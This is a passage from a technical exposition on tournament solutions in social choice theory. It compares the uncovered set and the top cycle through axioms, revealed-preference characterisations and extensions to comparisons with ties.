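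They prove that one version of the uncovered set is the only rule of a certain type that satisfies this condition, expansion, Condorcet consistency and two further axioms. The first of these two requires that a rule never reject an option because its results improved. The second specifies how to choose when every option in one group ties with every option in another. Their theorem covers ties, and the two axioms help determine the choice from triples, a step for which Moulin used neutrality and independence.

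They prove the upper bound by induction on menu size. Suppose the rule chooses only uncovered options from all menus of up to k options, where k is at least 3. If it chooses x from a menu of k + 1 options, it also chooses x from smaller menus whose union is the whole menu. So x is uncovered on each of these smaller menus, and because the uncovered set satisfies expansion, x is uncovered on the whole menu.

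Dutta and Laslier also show that the top cycle satisfies expansion but not their condition. Their counterexample is the running example without e, with the alternatives renamed. The top cycle chooses b from {a, b, c, d}, but it doesn't choose b from any smaller menu that contains a. They show that the *minimal covering set*, a refinement of the uncovered set, satisfies their condition but violates expansion, so neither condition implies the other.

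### Why triples?

The upper bound depends heavily on the limit of three. Suppose a choice may instead rely on menus of up to k options, where k is larger than three, and bottom layers are excluded from menus of up to that size. The largest rule that meets these requirements then chooses the options that reach every rival in at most k − 1 wins.

The proof is much the same. If a rule chooses x from a menu of at most k options, x is in that menu's top cycle, so it reaches every other option there in at most k − 1 wins. Conversely, suppose x reaches every rival on M within k − 1 wins. For any rival y, a shortest chain from x to y contains at most k options. On the menu of just these options, x also reaches all the others within k − 1 wins, so this menu supports the choice of x against y.

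When k is 3, the result is the uncovered set. When k is 4, b returns, because b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. When k is as large as the menu, the result is the top cycle. In Moulin's family of 100 options, setting k to 3 leaves only options 1, 2 and 100. Raising k to 4 brings back all the others, because each of them beats option 100, which beats option 1, which beats everything else.

A limit of two would be too strict, since only a Condorcet winner could meet it and some menus have none. Three is the smallest limit that leaves something to choose from every menu. This distinguishes three from other limits, but it doesn't show that one should prefer the smallest workable limit.

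Dutta and Laslier's version offers a better defence because it doesn't start with the number three. Whenever a rule accepts an option from a menu of four or more, choices from smaller menus should explain why. These explanations have to stop at menus of three, because choices from pairs cannot explain the choice from a cycle of three. On this view, accepting a from {a, c, d} is a necessary exception, while accepting b from {a, b, c, d} is an unnecessary one, since a, c and d are already available.

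A defender of the top cycle can reply that both cases rest on the same kind of reason. On the triple, a loses to d but beats c, which beats d. On the menu of four, b loses to a but beats c, which beats d, which beats a. If a chain of two wins makes a acceptable despite its loss, the uncovered set's defender needs a reason why a chain of three doesn't do the same for b. Voters' rankings provide a reason when the comparisons come from them, because a longer chain can lead from an option to another that every voter prefers to it, as it does here, while a chain of two cannot. The case for stopping at two wins is weaker when the comparisons have some other source.

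Brandt describes the uncovered set using large menus instead of small ones. He takes all the menus within M that have a Condorcet winner, keeps those not contained in a larger such menu, and chooses their winners. In the running example, three menus remain: {a, b, c, e}, won by a; {a, b, d, e}, won by d; and {c, d, e}, won by c. The largest menu that b wins, {b, c, e}, is dropped because {a, b, c, e} contains it. This description doesn't limit the length of chains, but it relies on a comparable judgement that b's wins shouldn't count in its favour if a has them all and also beats b.

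### The gamma-hull

If a rule violates expansion, one can repair it by adding options to its choices. The smallest such repair gives the finest coarsening of the rule that satisfies expansion. Brandt and Dong call this the *gamma-hull*, after gamma, Sen's name for expansion.

The smallest repair always exists. From each set, it chooses the options chosen by every rule that satisfies expansion and chooses at least what the original rule chooses. Its choice is never empty, because it contains the original choice. It also satisfies expansion, because if all of these rules choose x from A and from B, they all choose x from A ∪ B.

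Brandt and Dong give a direct test for whether the hull chooses an option x from a menu M. It does exactly when, for every other option y in M, the original rule chooses x from some menu within M that contains both x and y. Any coarsening that satisfies expansion must choose every x that passes, because it chooses x from each of these menus and together they make up M. The rule that chooses only these options also satisfies expansion, because an option that passes the test on A and on B passes it on A ∪ B.

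One of their examples starts from the rule that chooses every option some voter ranks first. That rule's hull chooses every option that isn't Pareto-dominated, meaning that no single rival is better for every voter. If x is such an option, then for each rival y some voter prefers x to y and so ranks x first on {x, y}.

The test for the hull resembles the triple condition but allows supporting menus of any size. If a rule satisfies both expansion and the triple condition, its choices from pairs and triples determine all its other choices. Expansion alone allows a rule to accept new options on larger menus, as the following construction shows.

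Consider a rule that agrees with the uncovered set except on menus with the same pattern of wins as the full menu of the running example. On those menus, the rule also chooses the option that loses to all the others, which is e in the example. Option e then passes the hull's test on the full menu, because the rule chooses e from that menu and it contains every rival. Option b still fails, because the rule never chooses b from a menu that contains a. The hull of this rule therefore chooses {a, c, d, e} from the full menu.

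This hull satisfies all four of Moulin's axioms. It inherits neutrality and independence because the test uses only choices from menus within M. It inherits Condorcet consistency because a Condorcet winner on M also wins on every smaller menu that contains it, so none of these menus can support another option against it. The four axioms therefore allow a rule to accept e, which loses every comparison, and reject b, which wins two. On the full menu, they permit exactly four choice sets, each containing a, c and d, with or without b and with or without e.

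The hull also connects the uncovered set with finer rules. Copeland's rule chooses only a and d from the full menu. Its hull adds c, because Copeland's rule chooses c from {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} and {c, e}. It doesn't add b, because Copeland's rule never chooses b when a is available. In this example, the hull of Copeland's rule is the uncovered set.

The same is true in every tournament, and for other rules besides Copeland's. Take any rule that satisfies neutrality, independence and Condorcet consistency and never chooses a covered option. Its hull satisfies all four of Moulin's axioms, so the hull contains the uncovered set. The hull can't be larger, because the uncovered set satisfies expansion and contains every option the rule chooses. The result changes when ties are possible. Brandt and Dong report that the hull of Copeland's rule then differs from every rule they know.

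Slater's rule, which is based on the closest ranking, also has the uncovered set as its hull in tournaments. Someone can use it to choose only d from the full menu, but must then reject c there while accepting it from {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} and {c, e}. Anyone who keeps expansion along with the other three axioms must accept c from the full menu.

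## Recognising the two rules from observed choices

Suppose a committee announces which proposals it would accept from each menu but keeps its votes secret. An observer may want to know whether these choices could have come from the top cycle or the uncovered set of some hidden tournament. If they could, then by McGarvey's theorem some set of voters, deciding each pair by majority, would have produced that tournament. The same question arises about a single person whose comparisons nobody can observe.

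Both rules choose only the winner from a pair, so the choices from pairs reveal the tournament if there is one. An observer could then work out what the rule chooses from every larger menu and compare this with the observed choices. Several theorems replace this calculation with conditions on the choices themselves. These conditions show what behaviour each rule allows, and sometimes two observations are enough to refute a rule.

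### The weakened axiom and the top cycle

Someone who maximises utility always picks the highest-ranked available options, and so satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. The top cycle violates the axiom because it includes both a and d when the options are {a, c, d}, but only d when they are {a, d}.

Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, weaken the axiom so that it forbids only reversals, where a chooser accepts x and rejects y on one menu but accepts y and rejects x on another. The choices from {a, c, d} and {a, d} satisfy the weaker axiom because the chooser doesn't reject d on the larger menu.

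By itself, the weakened axiom holds exactly when some fixed complete relation, possibly with cycles and ties, explains the choices as follows. Each menu has a cut-off option z, and the chooser accepts z and every option that reaches z through a chain on that menu in which each option is at least as good as the next. In other words, every accepted option is strictly better than every rejected one. The weakened axiom is therefore Condorcet transitivity for an observer who cannot see the comparisons.

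To prove this, take choices that satisfy the axiom, and count x as at least as good as y if the chooser never accepts y while rejecting x. The axiom ensures that this holds in at least one direction for any two options, so the relation is complete. If the chooser accepts x and rejects y from some menu, then y isn't at least as good as x, so x is strictly better. The accepted options therefore make up one or more top layers of the menu, and any option in the lowest of these layers can serve as z. Conversely, if accepted options are always strictly better than rejected ones, no reversal can occur, because x and y would each have to be strictly better than the other.

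The axiom still allows a great deal, including accepting everything from every menu. Ehlers and Sprumont need further axioms to arrive at the top cycle of a fixed tournament. Lombardi (2007), in *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, lists three:

- The chooser accepts exactly one option from every pair.
- If the chooser picks x from every pair that x forms with another option on the menu, they accept x alone from the menu.
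- If the chooser accepts x from a menu of three or more options, they still accept x after the removal of some other option.

Under these conditions, the choices from pairs form a tournament. The weakened axiom then implies that every accepted option beats every rejected one, so the chooser accepts at least the whole top cycle. Suppose the chooser follows the top cycle on all smaller menus but accepts some y outside it on this one. If the top cycle has only one member, that member beats every other option, so the second condition rules out y. Otherwise the top cycle has at least three members, and after any single removal there is still a member that y cannot reach, so the chooser would reject y after every removal, which the third condition forbids.

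### Lombardi's conditions for the uncovered set

Lombardi proves that a choice function comes from the uncovered set of some tournament exactly when it satisfies five conditions:

- *Resoluteness.* The chooser accepts exactly one option from every pair.
- *Expansion.* Accepting x from several menus means accepting it from their union.
- *Binary dominance consistency.* This is Condorcet consistency, with choices from pairs showing which option is the winner.
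- *Weakened Chernoff.* If they accept x from a menu of more than three options, then for each other option y there is a smaller menu within it that contains both x and y and from which they also accept x.
- *Non-discrimination.* If their choices from the three pairs among x, y and z run in a circle, they accept all three from {x, y, z}.

Sen illustrated contraction, also called Chernoff, with an example from sport. If the world champion is a Pakistani, that person must also be the champion of Pakistan. In Lombardi's weaker version, an Italian athlete can't become world champion if they never win a competition in which a certain Pakistani athlete takes part.

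Moulin's theorem uses neutrality and independence, which presuppose a known tournament. Lombardi's conditions refer only to choices, so an observer can check them directly.

The proof uses the choices from pairs to define the tournament. Binary dominance consistency and non-discrimination then make the choices from triples agree with the tournament's uncovered set. For a larger menu, suppose the chooser follows the uncovered set on every smaller menu. If y covers x in the larger menu, it also covers x in every smaller menu that contains both. The chooser therefore never accepts x from those smaller menus, so weakened Chernoff forbids accepting x from the larger one. If nothing covers x, expansion requires the chooser to accept x, as in the proof of Moulin's theorem. Like Dutta and Laslier's condition, weakened Chernoff implies the triple condition.

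Lombardi shows that none of the five conditions is redundant, using the running example without e and with the options renamed. Someone who accepts the uncovered set from every smaller menu, but just a and d from {a, b, c, d}, violates only expansion. Someone who chooses only among a, c and d, and accepts just a and c when all three are available, violates only non-discrimination.

In a joint chapter, Lombardi and Marco Mariotti apply the same idea to bargaining, where a solution selects reasonable ways to divide a surplus. They treat the solution as a scheme that a committee might ratify, and the tournament represents the committee's majority preferences. A committee could have ratified the scheme in this way only if some tournament has the selected divisions as its uncovered set.

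### Two choosers who differ on one menu

Suppose Ana and Ben choose from every menu within {a, b, c, d}. Ana follows the top cycle of the running example and Ben follows its uncovered set. They agree on every menu except {a, b, c, d} itself.

| Menu | Ana accepts | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
| {a, c} | a | a |
| {a, d} | d | d |
| {b, c} | b | b |
| {b, d} | d | d |
| {c, d} | c | c |
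| {a, b, c} | a | a |
| {a, b, d} | d | d |
| {a, c, d} | a, c, d | a, c, d |
| {b, c, d} | b, c, d | b, c, d |
| {a, b, c, d} | a, b, c, d | a, c, d |

Ana satisfies the weakened axiom, because each option she rejects loses to every option she accepts when she chooses between just those two. But she fails Lombardi's test, because accepting b from the full menu violates weakened Chernoff.

Ben passes Lombardi's test. He violates the weakened axiom because he accepts c and rejects b on the full menu, but accepts b and rejects c from {b, c}. These two observations alone show that no top cycle can explain his choices. Lombardi makes the same point with five options, but four are enough. Three are too few because the two rules agree on all menus of up to three options.

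Both rules allow very few patterns of choice. With four options there are 11 menus of two or more, and 26,254,935 ways to accept at least one option from each menu. Each rule can produce only 64 of these patterns, one for each possible tournament. Forty patterns can come from either rule, including the 24 in which the choices follow a strict ranking.

The other 24 tournaments contain a cycle of four, and the two rules choose differently in each. With more options, the rules still agree on every menu exactly when the tournament has no such cycle, because a top cycle of four or more options always contains one. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter therefore needs someone whose pairwise choices form a cycle of four. That person's choice from all four options together shows which rule, if either, fits.

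Utility maximisation rules out both Ana's and Ben's circular choices from pairs and their violations of contraction. Only Ben reverses himself outright between two options, so someone who regards such reversals as the clearest sign of irrationality has a reason to prefer the top cycle. But Ana has to accept b from the full menu, although she never accepts it from a smaller menu containing a.

### Chains of limited length

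Costa (2022), in *Essays on Decision Theory*, puts both rules in one family by limiting the length of chains to k steps. The chooser accepts an option if it can reach every other option in at most k steps, each leading to an option no better than the one before. Without ties, k = 2 gives the uncovered set. Removing the limit gives the top cycle. Costa calls these *king-chicken* rules, after Stephen Maurer's story about dominance in a flock of hens.

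Four conditions characterise the rule for each k, with the comparisons inferred from pairs as before:

- Smith's consistency
- expansion
- strong expansion, but only when the larger menu has at most k + 1 options
- if the chooser accepts x from a menu, then for each rival y they also accept x from some menu of at most k + 1 options within it that contains both

The number k + 1 appears because a chain of k steps contains at most k + 1 options. Suppose such a chain leads from x to y, and consider the menu of just the options on it. The chooser must accept at least one option from this menu. If it isn't x, they also accept the option just before it on the chain when choosing between the two, so limited strong expansion requires them to accept that earlier option from the chain's menu too. Repeating the argument shows that they accept x. The chooser therefore accepts x from one such menu for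 every rival y, and expansion requires them to accept x when these menus are combined.

Conversely, Smith's consistency and the last condition exclude every option that needs more than k steps to reach some rival, by the same argument as in the previous section for supporting menus of more than three options.

Raising k strengthens the third condition and weakens the fourth, so the top cycle satisfies a stronger form of the third and the uncovered set a stronger form of the fourth. Costa interprets the fourth as a limit on how complex the reasoning behind a choice may be. An observer could try to estimate this limit from someone's choices. Ben's choices fit k = 2, while Ana's require at least k = 3. Estimating a larger limit takes an experiment with more options, because distinguishing k from k + 1 requires at least k + 2 of them.

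Costa's theorem also covers ties and infinitely many options, which Lombardi's doesn't. When comparing the two, Costa mistakenly restates weakened Chernoff for menus of three or more options. Lombardi's original applies only to menus of more than three. Costa's version would rule out every option in a cycle of three.

### Sure preferences and hesitant ones

Ana and Ben treat all their choices from pairs alike, but people find some comparisons easy and others hard. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, represent this difference with two relations. The *core* relation contains the comparisons the chooser is sure of. It is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The *revealed* relation contains all the choices from pairs, including the hesitant ones, so it is complete but may be cyclic.

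The two relations must be consistent with each other. If the chooser is sure that x is better than y, they must pick x alone from {x, y}. If they pick x over y, perhaps with hesitation, and are sure that y is at least as good as z, they must also be willing to pick x over z. The same holds if they are sure that x is at least as good as y and pick y over z, perhaps with hesitation.

The chooser first removes from any menu the options that are surely worse than another available option, then accepts the top cycle of the rest. In a committee, the core relation could be unanimous preference and the revealed relation could be majority preference. In the running example, all the voters prefer a to b but disagree about every other pair among a, b, c and d. The committee therefore removes b from the full menu and accepts a, c and d, which form a cycle. It makes the same choices as Ben on every menu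 within {a, b, c, d}.

Ben's table could thus come from using the uncovered set, or from using the top cycle after removing options he is sure are worse. A further option g could distinguish these explanations. Suppose b beats g and g beats a, so that a, b and g form a cycle. The uncovered set then accepts b from {a, b, g} but still rejects it from {a, b, c, d}. A preference structure can't produce both choices, because rejecting b from {a, b, c, d} while accepting the other three requires a sure preference for a over b, which would exclude b whenever a is available.

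Nishimura and Ok also show how to recover the two relations from choices, provided that some preference structure explains them. Choices from pairs give the revealed relation. The chooser surely prefers x to y if they never accept y when x is available, and is surely indifferent if exchanging one for the other never changes a choice. These relations form the largest preference structure that fits the choices. The method finds no sure preference in Ana's table and one in Ben's, a over b, which is the only comparison among the four options on which the voters agree.

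Unlike the top cycle and the uncovered set, this model can violate expansion. An option may be acceptable on a small menu only because of a chain through a second option, and a larger menu may contain something surely better than that second option. Nishimura and Ok give a five-option example of this.

Under the model, someone who accepts x from {x, y}, whether alone or with y, can't accept y alone from {x, y, z}. The model also satisfies the Aizerman condition. Anyone who accepts exactly one option from every menu must be maximising an ordinary ranking, so the model differs from utility maximisation only for people who sometimes accept several options.

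### Choosers who sometimes decline

In every model so far, the chooser must accept something from each menu. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2021), in *Choice functions and hard choices*, drop this requirement and call a menu a *hard choice* if the chooser can't justify accepting anything from it. An example is a choice between two careers that both look very successful but offer values the person can't compare.

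Their version of the top cycle accepts the options that reach every other option through a chain of choices from pairs. If there are none, the chooser accepts nothing. Two axioms are enough to characterise it:

- If the chooser accepts x from one menu, and accepts from another menu some option that was also on the first, they accept x from the union of the two menus.
- If the chooser never accepts an option in B from a pair with an option in A, they accept nothing in B from the union of A and B.

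The first axiom links choices into chains, one step at a time. If the chooser accepts a from {a, b} and b from {b, c}, they must accept a from {a, b, c}, even if they can't decide between a and c. The second axiom excludes any option that can't reach every other option through such a chain. It plays a similar role to Smith's consistency but also applies where the chooser has declined to choose. If the options split into two groups, A and B, and the chooser declines every pair with one member from each, the axiom excludes every option.

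Under these axioms, a hard choice arises only when two options at the top of a menu cannot reach each other, so cycles alone never cause one. A hard choice therefore requires a pair from which the chooser accepts neither option, but such a pair is not enough to make the choice from a larger menu hard. If Ana couldn't decide between a and c, she would accept nothing from {a, c}. She would still accept all four options from the full menu, because the cycle from a through b, c and d back to a would still connect them.

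Van Hees and colleagues state in a corollary that a menu is hard whenever its top options include an undecided pair. Ana's case is a counterexample to the corollary, but it doesn't affect their main theorem. Under that theorem, adding b and d to a hard choice between a and c can make both a and c acceptable, which utility maximisation forbids.

### Evidence from recorded choices

These characterisations are theoretical results, presented without tests on recorded choices. Lombardi partly motivates the work with experiments in which people's choices ran in circles or depended on the menu, and with studies suggesting that people compare products attribute by attribute and favour the one that is better on most attributes. Such findings count against utility maximisation, but they don't show that people respond to cycles with either rule.

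Observed cycles may also be mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) points out that the violations of transitivity regularly found in data would pose little problem for standard models if they came only from noise in people's decisions. A person with an ordinary ranking who sometimes picks the wrong option can produce a cycle of choices. With only one observation per menu, we can't distinguish this person from Ana or Ben.

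The closest empirical work addresses a different question, what to recommend to someone whose choices are inconsistent. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2019) uses laboratory and field data to compare two ways of removing cycles from revealed preferences. One keeps a preference for x over y only if the person never chose y when both were available, which is also how Nishimura and Ok identify a strict sure preference. The other uses the transitive core, which Nishimura (2018) developed in *The transitive core* to infer someone's true preferences when some of their choices are mistakes. This method keeps a comparison between x and y only if comparisons with every third option support it. Costa notes that in a tournament this is the same as covering.

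For most people in the data, both methods left little doubt about what to select from each menu. A relation much like covering settled most cases, which is mildly encouraging for the uncovered set as a source of advice but isn't evidence that people use it to choose.

Testing the rules directly is difficult because both theorems assume that the observer sees the choice from every menu, and ten options already give 1,013 menus of two or more. Experiments also often record one pick per menu, while the theorems concern everything the person would accept. If an experimenter treats a single pick as the whole choice, the data will violate both rules at the first cycle of three options, where the rules require the person to accept all three. A workable test would use four options, ask people to mark every acceptable one, and repeat the questions to separate stable cycles from mistakes.

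## Comparisons with ties or gaps

So far every pair of options has had a winner, but many real comparisons produce none. A committee with an even number of voters can split equally, and voters can be indifferent. Whether two options tie also depends on the voting rule. Suppose three voters prefer one option, two prefer another and two are indifferent. As Miller points out, the more popular option wins under relative majority rule, where three votes beat two. Under absolute majority rule it needs four of the seven votes, so the two options tie. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* studies how to assign houses to people, a problem where ties are hard to avoid. If two people agree on which of two houses is better, swapping those houses between them helps one and harms the other, so the two assignments tie. Comparisons can also have gaps, either because nobody has compared two options or because they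 can't be compared.

Four voters and three options are enough for an example:

- Voters 1 and 2: x, y, z
- Voter 3: y, z, x
- Voter 4: z, x, y

Three of the four prefer x to y, three prefer y to z, and x and z tie. This is a cycle of three with one win replaced by a tie. From here on, x, y and z are these three options, and p, q and r stand for any options.

In a tournament, beating an option is the same as not losing to it, so a definition can use either condition. When options can tie, the two conditions differ. Suppose z beats nothing, loses to y, and ties with x, which beats y. Whether z can answer its loss to y through x depends on whether a tie counts as a step in a chain. The tournament definitions leave this open, and each way of settling it gives a different rule. All the rules below that ignore the size of a win use only the list of wins, so they treat ties and gaps alike.

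### Three versions of the top cycle

The *Smith set*, or weak top cycle, contains the options that can reach every other option by steps that are each a win or a tie. It is still the smallest dominating set. When x beats y, y beats z and z ties with x, the Smith set of {x, y, z} contains all three options. Option x is not a dominating set by itself, since it doesn't beat z.

The *Schwartz set* counts only wins. It uses the earlier definition by transitive closure: an option belongs to the set if it can reach, through a chain of wins, every option that can reach it that way. The definition doesn't require an option to reach every other option, because two tied options would then both fail. Here wins lead from x to y and from y to z, and none lead back, so the Schwartz set is {x}. Thomas Schwartz defined both versions and called this one GOTCHA.

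Duggan adds the *untrapped set*. An option p *traps* q if p beats q and no chain of wins leads from q back to p. The untrapped set contains every option that no other option traps. In the example, x traps y and y traps z, so again only x remains.

Adding an option w that ties with x, loses to z and beats y separates these two rules. Then y, z and w form a cycle of wins, and x beats y. The Schwartz set is still {x}, because x reaches all the others and none reaches x. But the Schwartz rule chooses z from {x, z}, where the two tie, and from the cycle {y, z, w}, so expansion would require it to choose z from all four. The rule breaks expansion because x can exclude z through y without beating z.

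The untrapped set chooses x, z and w from this menu. Only y beats z, and z has a chain of wins back to y through w. In general, suppose p is untrapped in both A and B, and some q in A ∪ B beats p. Then q is in A or B, and p has a chain of wins back to q within that set. Adding options doesn't remove the chain, so the untrapped set satisfies expansion.

The Schwartz set lies inside the untrapped set, because its members have a chain of wins back to anything that beats them. The untrapped set lies inside the Smith set, because members of the Smith set trap everything outside it.

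Brandt and Dong show that the characterisation by strong expansion extends to the Smith set if the rule must also choose both options from a tied pair. Under these conditions, a rule that chooses an option must also choose whatever beats it or ties with it. A rule that chooses x must therefore also choose z, and then y. Neither of the other two versions satisfies even the Aizerman condition, because both reject y and z from {x, y, z} but choose z once y is removed.

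Strong expansion can have a serious drawback. If option 100 in Moulin's family of 100 options ties with option 1 instead of beating it, the result is a ranking in which the top and bottom options tie. Because of that one tie, the Smith set contains all 100 options, while the other two versions contain only option 1.

### Four versions of covering

In a tournament, if p beats everything q beats, then everything that beats p also beats q. With ties, neither condition implies the other. In the example, nothing beats x, so the second condition holds trivially for x over y, but the first fails because y beats z and x does not. Different authors kept different conditions, and the resulting relations are named after them. All four versions below require p to beat q.

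| Version | Further condition for p to cover q | Two-step paths that count | Choice from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillies | Everything that beats p beats q | Win–win, tie–win | x, z |
| Bordes | p beats everything q beats | Win–win, win–tie | x, y |
| McKelvey | Both of these conditions | Win–win, tie–win, win–tie | x, y, z |
| Deep | p beats everything q beats or ties with | Any two steps | x, y, z |

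An option is uncovered if, for every rival, it beats the rival, ties with it or has a path of the listed kind to it. Option z loses to y but ties with x, which beats y, so the Gillies version keeps z. Option y loses to x but beats z, which ties with x, so the Bordes version keeps y. McKelvey's version accepts both kinds of path, so it keeps both y and z.

Duggan introduced the deep version, which also allows two ties in a row. If y ties with z in the example instead of beating it, then y beats nothing and loses to x, so the Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey versions all exclude it. The deep version includes y because y ties with z, which ties with x. These results can come from two voters who rank the options x, y, z and two who rank them z, x, y. All four prefer x to y, so the deep uncovered set, unlike the McKelvey set, can contain a Pareto-dominated option.

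Versions that count more paths choose more options. The Gillies and Bordes sets therefore lie inside the McKelvey set, which lies inside the deep set, which lies inside the Smith set. But the Gillies and Bordes sets can have no options in common, as Duggan illustrates with six options. In one such relation, three inner options form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, and three outer options have the same numbers. Each outer option beats the inner option with its own number and loses to the inner option that beats that one. All other pairs tie.

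Each outer option then has one win, one loss and three ties, and each inner option has two wins, two losses and one tie. The Gillies set consists of the three outer options, and the Bordes set consists of the three inner ones. The sets differ because Gillies covering compares losses, which favours options that rarely lose, while Bordes covering compares wins, which favours options that often win. In a tournament, fewer losses always mean more wins, so this conflict can't arise.

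The choice of version has mattered in applied work. Miller reports Penn's observation that several studies of legislatures cite McKelvey but use the Gillies definition. Penn found that in a game where players vote on how to divide a sum of money, the Gillies and McKelvey sets contain every Pareto-optimal division, while the Bordes set contains only those in which more than half the players receive something.

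### Axioms that single out each version

The choice from {x, y, z} largely determines which version a set of axioms leads to. Suppose q beats p, and p has a two-step answer with exactly one tie. If p ties with r and r beats q, the three options repeat the pattern of the example, with p in the position of z. If p beats r and r ties with q, p is in the position of y. So if a rule satisfies expansion and chooses z in the example, options whose answer is a tie followed by a win also remain acceptable on larger menus. If such a rule chooses y, the same is true of options whose answer is a win followed by a tie.

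Now take a rule that satisfies expansion and the Aizerman condition and respects the choices from pairs. It must choose x, which is acceptable in both {x, y} and {x, z}. That leaves four possible choices, and each of three conditions excludes one of them:

- *The Aizerman condition* excludes {x}. Removing the unchosen y would leave a tie between x and z, and so would add z.
- *Weak idempotency*, the limited form of idempotency introduced earlier, excludes {x, y}. Since x beats y, only x would survive a second application of the rule.
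- *Condorcet transitivity on triples* excludes {x, z}, because y beats z.

With weak idempotency, the smallest remaining choice is {x, z}, the Gillies set. Brandt and Dong prove that this holds in general, so their characterisation of the uncovered set applies to the Gillies version when ties are possible.

For the lower bound, take an uncovered option p and a rival q that beats it. Because p is uncovered, some option r beats q, and p either beats r or ties with it. If p beats r, the three form a cycle, and the rule must choose all of them, as shown earlier. If p ties with r, then p is in the position of z, which the rule must also choose. Expansion then implies that the rule chooses p from the full menu.

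It remains to show that the Gillies set satisfies weak idempotency. Suppose it chose exactly p and q, and p beat q. Since q is uncovered, some r beats p but doesn't beat q. This r is covered, so p or q covers it. Option p can't cover r, because r beats p. Option q can't either, because then p, which beats q, would also have to beat r.

Replacing weak idempotency with Condorcet transitivity on triples gives the Bordes set, and imposing both conditions gives the McKelvey set. The deep set is the finest rule that satisfies expansion, the Aizerman condition and a stronger condition on triples, which requires the rule to choose any option that beats *or ties with* a chosen one. This last condition makes the rule choose the Pareto-dominated y when y ties with z.

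The result for the McKelvey set goes back to Peris and Subiza, who tried to keep as many of the tournament axioms as possible. They retain neutrality, independence, expansion, the Aizerman condition and Condorcet consistency, and add two axioms. Under the first, if a rule chooses exactly two options, they must tie. The second, the *Condorcet dominance principle*, applies when a menu divides into top, middle and bottom groups that meet three conditions. Options in the same group tie, every option beats every option in the group directly below, and nothing in the bottom group beats anything in the top group. If the rule chooses something from the middle or bottom group, it must also choose something from the group directly above.

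The example is the case with one option in each group and a tie between the top and bottom options. In this case, the dominance principle excludes {x, z}, and the axiom about pairs excludes {x, y}. Peris and Subiza prove that the McKelvey uncovered set is the smallest rule that satisfies all seven axioms.

### Comparisons with strengths

Dutta and Laslier start from a function g that assigns a number to each ordered pair of options, with g(q, p) = −g(p, q). A positive g(p, q) means p beats q, and zero means a tie. With votes, g can be the winning margin, so in the example, g(x, y) = 2, g(y, z) = 2 and g(x, z) = 0.

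The characterisation described earlier applies to McKelvey's version, which uses only the sign of g. It covers only one type of rule, defined as those that choose all three options whenever two wins and a tie form the pattern in the example. Dutta and Laslier call this definition purely descriptive, but it assumes exactly what separates McKelvey's version from those of Gillies and Bordes, so the theorem is not an independent reason to prefer McKelvey's.

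The axiom about tied groups gives a reason to reject the deep set. If every option in one group ties with every option in another, the rule must choose from each group separately and combine the results. When y ties with z, both options in {x, y} tie with z. The rule must then choose x from {x, y} and z from {z}, which leaves out y.

A rule can also use the sizes of the wins. Say that p covers q if p beats q and p's margin against every other option is at least as good as q's. Choosing the uncovered options under this definition satisfies expansion, but it may select an option that loses to every other. Suppose three options beat each other in a circle by 2, and each beats a fourth by 1. None of the three covers the fourth, because each loses by 2 to an option that beats the fourth by only 1. The rule can also choose another option alongside the Condorcet winner. If p beats q and r by 1 each,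 but q beats r by 5, then p doesn't cover q, and the rule chooses both p and q. Using margins this way therefore conflicts with Smith's consistency and Condorcet consistency, even without ties.

Dropping the requirement that p beat q would instead give a rule that violates expansion. The rule has some appeal, because in the example x does as well as z against every opponent and better against y, which looks like a good reason to reject z. But suppose we add an option u that beats x and z and ties with y. The rule accepts y from {u, y}, where the two tie, and from {x, y, z}, where neither x nor z does at least as well as y throughout. It rejects y from {u, x, y, z}, because u does at least as well as y against everything and better against x.

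Fishburn's 1977 version also allows one option to exclude another that it only ties with. It chooses only x from both {x, y, z} and {x, y, z, w}, so it violates expansion in the same way as the Schwartz set. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that the uncovered set handles groups of similar options well in tournaments, but Fishburn's version fails even the weaker requirement that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't affect how the rule treats the others.

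### Undominated options against members of a cycle

The axioms also need restating, because a maximal option is no longer always a Condorcet winner. In the example, x is maximal but ties with z, so it isn't a Condorcet winner. "Choose every maximal option" and "choose the Condorcet winner alone" are therefore separate requirements, and all the rules defined by wins and ties in this section meet both.

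A stronger restatement would require a rule to choose *only* maximal options whenever there are any, but this conflicts with neutrality, independence and expansion. Suppose an option ties with every member of a cycle of three. It is the only maximal option, because each of the others has lost once. But a rule that satisfies the three axioms must choose all four, because it chooses each member of the cycle both from the cycle alone and from its pair with the fourth option.

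In the menu {x, y, z, w}, the alternatives y, z and w form a cycle, and x beats y but ties with z and w. The Schwartz set excludes the whole cycle. The untrapped set and the Gillies set exclude only y, and the Bordes, McKelvey, deep and Smith sets exclude nothing. The Bordes set keeps y despite its loss to x because y beats z, which ties with x.

Smith's consistency can keep its original wording, which requires everything in the upper part to beat everything in the lower part. Rejecting the lower part whenever none of its options beats anything in the upper part would be too strong. If two options tie, either one can be the lower part, so the rule would reject both.

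Condorcet transitivity splits into two conditions. The weaker one requires a rule to choose any option that beats a chosen option, and it allows {x}. The stronger one requires every chosen option to beat every rejected one, so it rules out {x} because x doesn't beat z. Peris and Subiza use the stronger one. The Smith set is the smallest rule that satisfies it and the largest that satisfies Smith's consistency, as in a tournament. The weaker condition has no smallest rule, since different rules can choose different options from a tied pair.

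### Deleting wins beyond the cycles

Duggan's method of pooling the results of minimal deletions is another way to compare the versions. Deleting wins until no cycle remains gives the top cycle in tournaments, but the untrapped set when ties are possible. The example has no cycle of wins, so nothing is deleted and only x is undominated.

One can also keep deleting wins until those that remain are transitive. In the example, x beats y and y beats z, but x doesn't beat z, so one of the two wins must be deleted. Deleting y's win over z leaves x and z undominated, and deleting x's win over y leaves x and y. Pooling the two results gives all three options. Duggan calls the rule based on this kind of deletion the *uncaptured set*.

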